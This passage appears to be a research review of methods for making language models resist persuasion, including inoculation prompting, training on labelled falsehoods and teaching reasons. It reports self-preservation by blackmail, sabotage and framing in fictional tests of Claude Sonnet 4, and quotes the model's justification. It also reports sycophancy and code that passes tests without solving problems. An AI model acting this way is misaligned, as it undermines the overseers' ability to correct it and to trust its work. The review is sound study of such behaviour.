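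Balanced training helped much less on the knowledge questions. Llama still abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers, and it accepted fewer corrections than before.

Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison of the methods, with correcting a wrong answer counted as a hit and abandoning a right one as a false alarm. For the knowledge questions, *d′*, which measures how well the model told good corrections from bad ones, was 0.41 before training, 0.44 after resist-only training and 0.62 after balanced training. Resist-only training therefore made the model less likely to change its answers, but not noticeably better at distinguishing when it should. For the safety questions, *d′* rose from −1.0 to 0.2 with resist-only training and to 1.6 with balanced training. It was negative before training because misleading speakers had persuaded Llama more often than truthful ones did.

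The results on the two sets probably differed because good and bad corrections looked alike. Both began with the same sentence and used the same kinds of appeal, so telling them apart required some knowledge of the subject. After training, Llama could usually identify the safe answer, but it could correctly answer little more than a third of the knowledge questions. It could also have done well on the safety questions by learning to choose the safest option, whatever the speaker had argued.

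The speakers did not need clever arguments. Seven small open models gave up an average of 76 per cent of their right answers when the speakers only repeated the wrong answer, 74 per cent when they appealed to evidence, and about 66 per cent when they appealed to emotion. Training has to overcome a habit of deferring to the user in models like these, and success at that is weak evidence that they can find the flaw in a plausible but unsound argument. Arguments mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which gave up 32 per cent of right answers after repetition and 41 per cent after an appeal to evidence.

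A model can also reject valid corrections without having had resist-only training. On the safety questions, GPT-4o abandoned only 12 per cent of its right answers, but it accepted only 26 per cent of valid corrections.

### Why the same training can fail

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested fine-tuning on six models, all old by late 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. GPT-4o then wrote up to four rounds of persuasive messages for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked the question again separately, because a model can reject an argument in conversation and still change its answer.

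For each model, the researchers collected 500 cases in which it had been persuaded. They used 400 to train the model to resist persuasion by identifying the speaker's rhetorical tactics, and kept 100 for testing. This resembles technique-based inoculation, except that the model trains on its own failures.

The table compares this training with a prompt telling the model to keep its correct answers even against persuasive arguments. The numbers are robustness scores, where 100 means persuasion never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

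| Model | No protection | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to persuade but hardly changed the two Llama models. Fine-tuning beat prompting on only three of the six models, by 4 to 7 points. Each model was tested on about 100 cases, so some of those differences could be due to chance. For the larger Llama model, adding one sentence to the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning.

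Tan and colleagues had considerable success with a different Llama model, so these Llama results don't mean that training cannot protect this family of models. Tan and colleagues probably had much more training data, because they used preference pairs and made six for each question and type of appeal. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the open models by another method, which could explain part of the gap between the models' results.

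Larger models were not always more resistant to persuasion. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted better than the 72-billion-parameter version, scoring 49.3 against 32.5 on the full set of questions. In Omar, Sorin and colleagues' study of false medical claims, larger models generally did better, but those models judged a single prompt and did not face a speaker who kept arguing.

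Huang and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. This request lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness by about 19 points on average, although research on people suggests that expressing an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it. Some of the fine-tuned models were just as sensitive to the request. The trained version of Mistral scored 79.3 without it and 51.2 with it. A small change in the conversation's format could therefore remove much of the protection.

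This seems to conflict with Kanaan and colleagues' finding that models did less harm after rating a notice's credibility, but the questions were different. Asking a model whether a message is credible directs its attention to possible faults in the message, while asking how confident it is directs its attention to those in its own answer.

After training, the models still answered most questions correctly before persuasion, so they had not lost much knowledge. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models would accept valid corrections, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 98.6 could reflect either an ability to tell good arguments from bad ones or a general resistance to changing answers, like the one resist-only training produced in Llama.

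### Training on labelled falsehoods

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunization", which trains a model on false claims that aren't part of a conversation. Each training example contains a claim, a label marking it as false, and a correction. The label matters because a model trained on the claims alone might learn to repeat them.

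In a version revised in 2026, the researchers tested this by training four small open models on 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, collected from fact-checkers and mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers. On average, the models rejected 76.0 per cent of 200 new false claims after training, up from 45.8 per cent before. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent, and their general knowledge hardly changed.

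False claims made up about 5 per cent of the training material. When the researchers varied this "dose" for Mistral 7B, the rejection rate rose from 47.5 per cent with no false claims to 79.0 per cent at a dose of 5 per cent and 85.0 per cent at a dose of 20 per cent. But at the highest dose, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.4 to 55.2.

Raza and colleagues also trained a model only on health claims, to test whether it would learn general signs of misinformation or only facts about health. It rejected 84.2 per cent of false health claims, 68.5 per cent of false science claims and 61.8 per cent of false political claims. They don't report its rejection rate for each subject before training. If those rates were all near the overall average of 45.8 per cent, the model improved about half as much on the other subjects as it did on health.

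All the claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. Some of the transfer from health to politics could therefore be response bias. The stable knowledge scores make wholesale rejection less likely, but answering an exam question is different from judging a claim that sounds like a rumour. Raza and colleagues recognise that such training could make models refuse legitimate questions that resemble misinformation, and leave the problem to future work. A simple test would be to add true claims that use the same suspicious phrases, such as "some experts believe".

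The method resembles issue-based inoculation, since each example pairs a false claim with its refutation. But the experiments included no attack in McGuire's sense, because nobody argued with the models after they rejected a claim.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two research teams published a method called *inoculation prompting*, which has little in common with McGuire's inoculation except the name. It is meant for training data that teaches a model a useful skill and a bad habit together. The researchers add to each training prompt an instruction asking for the bad habit, train the model on the data, then remove the instruction when they use the model. The model then shows less of the habit than if they had trained it without the instruction.

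In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering other questions. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered later questions in English, though still often in capitals.

Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the training data is surprising. A Spanish answer to an English question is unexpected, so the model has to change its general behaviour to produce one. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model has less to change, and it can learn to use Spanish only when that instruction is present.

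Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to more serious habits, including writing code that passes the visible test without solving the problem and *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which users always proposed a correct solution and the model always praised it. This also taught the model to agree with incorrect solutions, but less so if the training prompts had stated that the user was correct.

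This experiment comes closest to persuasion, because a sycophantic model is easy to talk out of a right answer. But the method reduced the sycophancy that the training data would otherwise have created. It did not show the model a misleading argument or teach it how to answer one.

The effect can depend on small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better if they produced more of the bad behaviour before training. That could be a problem with models that refuse harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models refused. The researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a stronger instruction, which told the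 model to play a villainous adviser.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the habit in a trained model, even without a direct request for it.

### Would it protect a medical model?

Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, a doctoral student at Cambridge, recommend inoculation prompting in a commentary on Omar, Sorin and colleagues' study of false medical claims. According to HealthExec, they suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims with a prompt that tells it to produce misinformation. They expect the model to then understand health misinformation better and be more likely to tell the truth or push back on false claims when a later prompt asks it to be helpful.

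The proposal only partly resembles van der Linden's game *Bad News*, in which players learn by producing misinformation. Experiments on inoculation prompting support the idea that an instruction can limit a model's bad behavior to cases where it is prompted to behave that way. A developer who had to train a model on data containing false health claims would have good reason to try inoculation prompting.

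It is much less clear that the model would get better at recognising other people's false claims. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues propose that the method works because the model learns less from the data about how to behave in ordinary conversations. *Bad News*, by contrast, is supposed to give players a skill they can use elsewhere. The Spanish experiment did not test whether the model got better at noticing Spanish, and Gemma's maths training did not teach it to refute wrong solutions.

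If a developer has no need to train on false claims, doing so also adds a risk, because the model could learn to write better health misinformation on request. A more direct way to teach the model to push back is to train it on labelled claims with corrections, or on conversations in which the better reply refutes a misleading speaker.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Any training method might work only on cases that resemble the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines this problem for ethical behaviour rather than resistance to persuasion, but it offers some of the most useful evidence on what kind of training carries over to new cases.

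In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then generated new responses to similar dilemmas using a prompt that encouraged the assistant to think about ethics, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of responses, but it explained its values and reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and training on a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1 per cent.

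In a third set of examples, which looked quite different from the tests, a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave advice, without having to act or being under any threat itself. Training on these conversations improved the test results as much as training on the large set of dilemmas that resembled the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behaviour on a separate automated audit covering many other situations, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

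Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the one in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

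Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than only demonstrating good behaviour, and that doing both works best. Comparing the two sets of good responses supports this, because the assistant refused to misbehave in both. However, the responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. That step could have improved the advice as well as the reasons in it.

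For persuasion, the result suggests testing trained models on conversations that look nothing like the training examples. Tan and colleagues used new questions but kept the format and types of appeal from training. Raza and colleagues ran a harder test by moving from health claims to politics, and their results were noticeably worse on politics.

### Unsound moral arguments

In the blackmail tests, the model itself makes something close to a sophistical moral argument. In one test, Claude's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that being shut down would prevent this, that the stakes were high, and that using an engineer's affair as leverage was therefore justified, while admitting that this "could be considered blackmail". After training on the advice conversations, it considered the same plan but answered that a good goal does not justify every means, and that the company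 had the right to shut it down.

Two other results are closer to exposing a model to bad arguments from outside. In one, Kutasov and colleagues added tools and more complex prompts to some of their training conversations. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which a harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. With these conversations added to the training, the model's behaviour in the fictional tests improved somewhat faster. The researchers changed the tools and the prompts together, so the result does not show how much the bad justifications contributed.

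They also trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and they report that this reduced misbehaviour further. This is nearly the reverse of inoculation prompting, which puts a bad instruction before a bad response. It is closer to McGuire's idea than inoculation prompting is, because the model sees pressure to do wrong together with an example of resisting it.

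None of these experiments trained a model on moral arguments whose flaw is hard to find, such as the one that starts with the runaway boxcar and concludes that a surgeon may kill a visitor. To use preference optimisation on that argument, someone would have to choose the better reply, and people disagree about which step the reply should reject.

A developer could avoid this disagreement by rewarding every reply that rejects the conclusion. That would probably make the model harder to persuade, but the model might also reject legitimate arguments of the same form, such as the argument that if we should rescue a child drowning nearby, we should also help children abroad. A balanced training set would need both manipulative and legitimate arguments, and replies that admit uncertainty about which step is faulty without accepting the conclusion.
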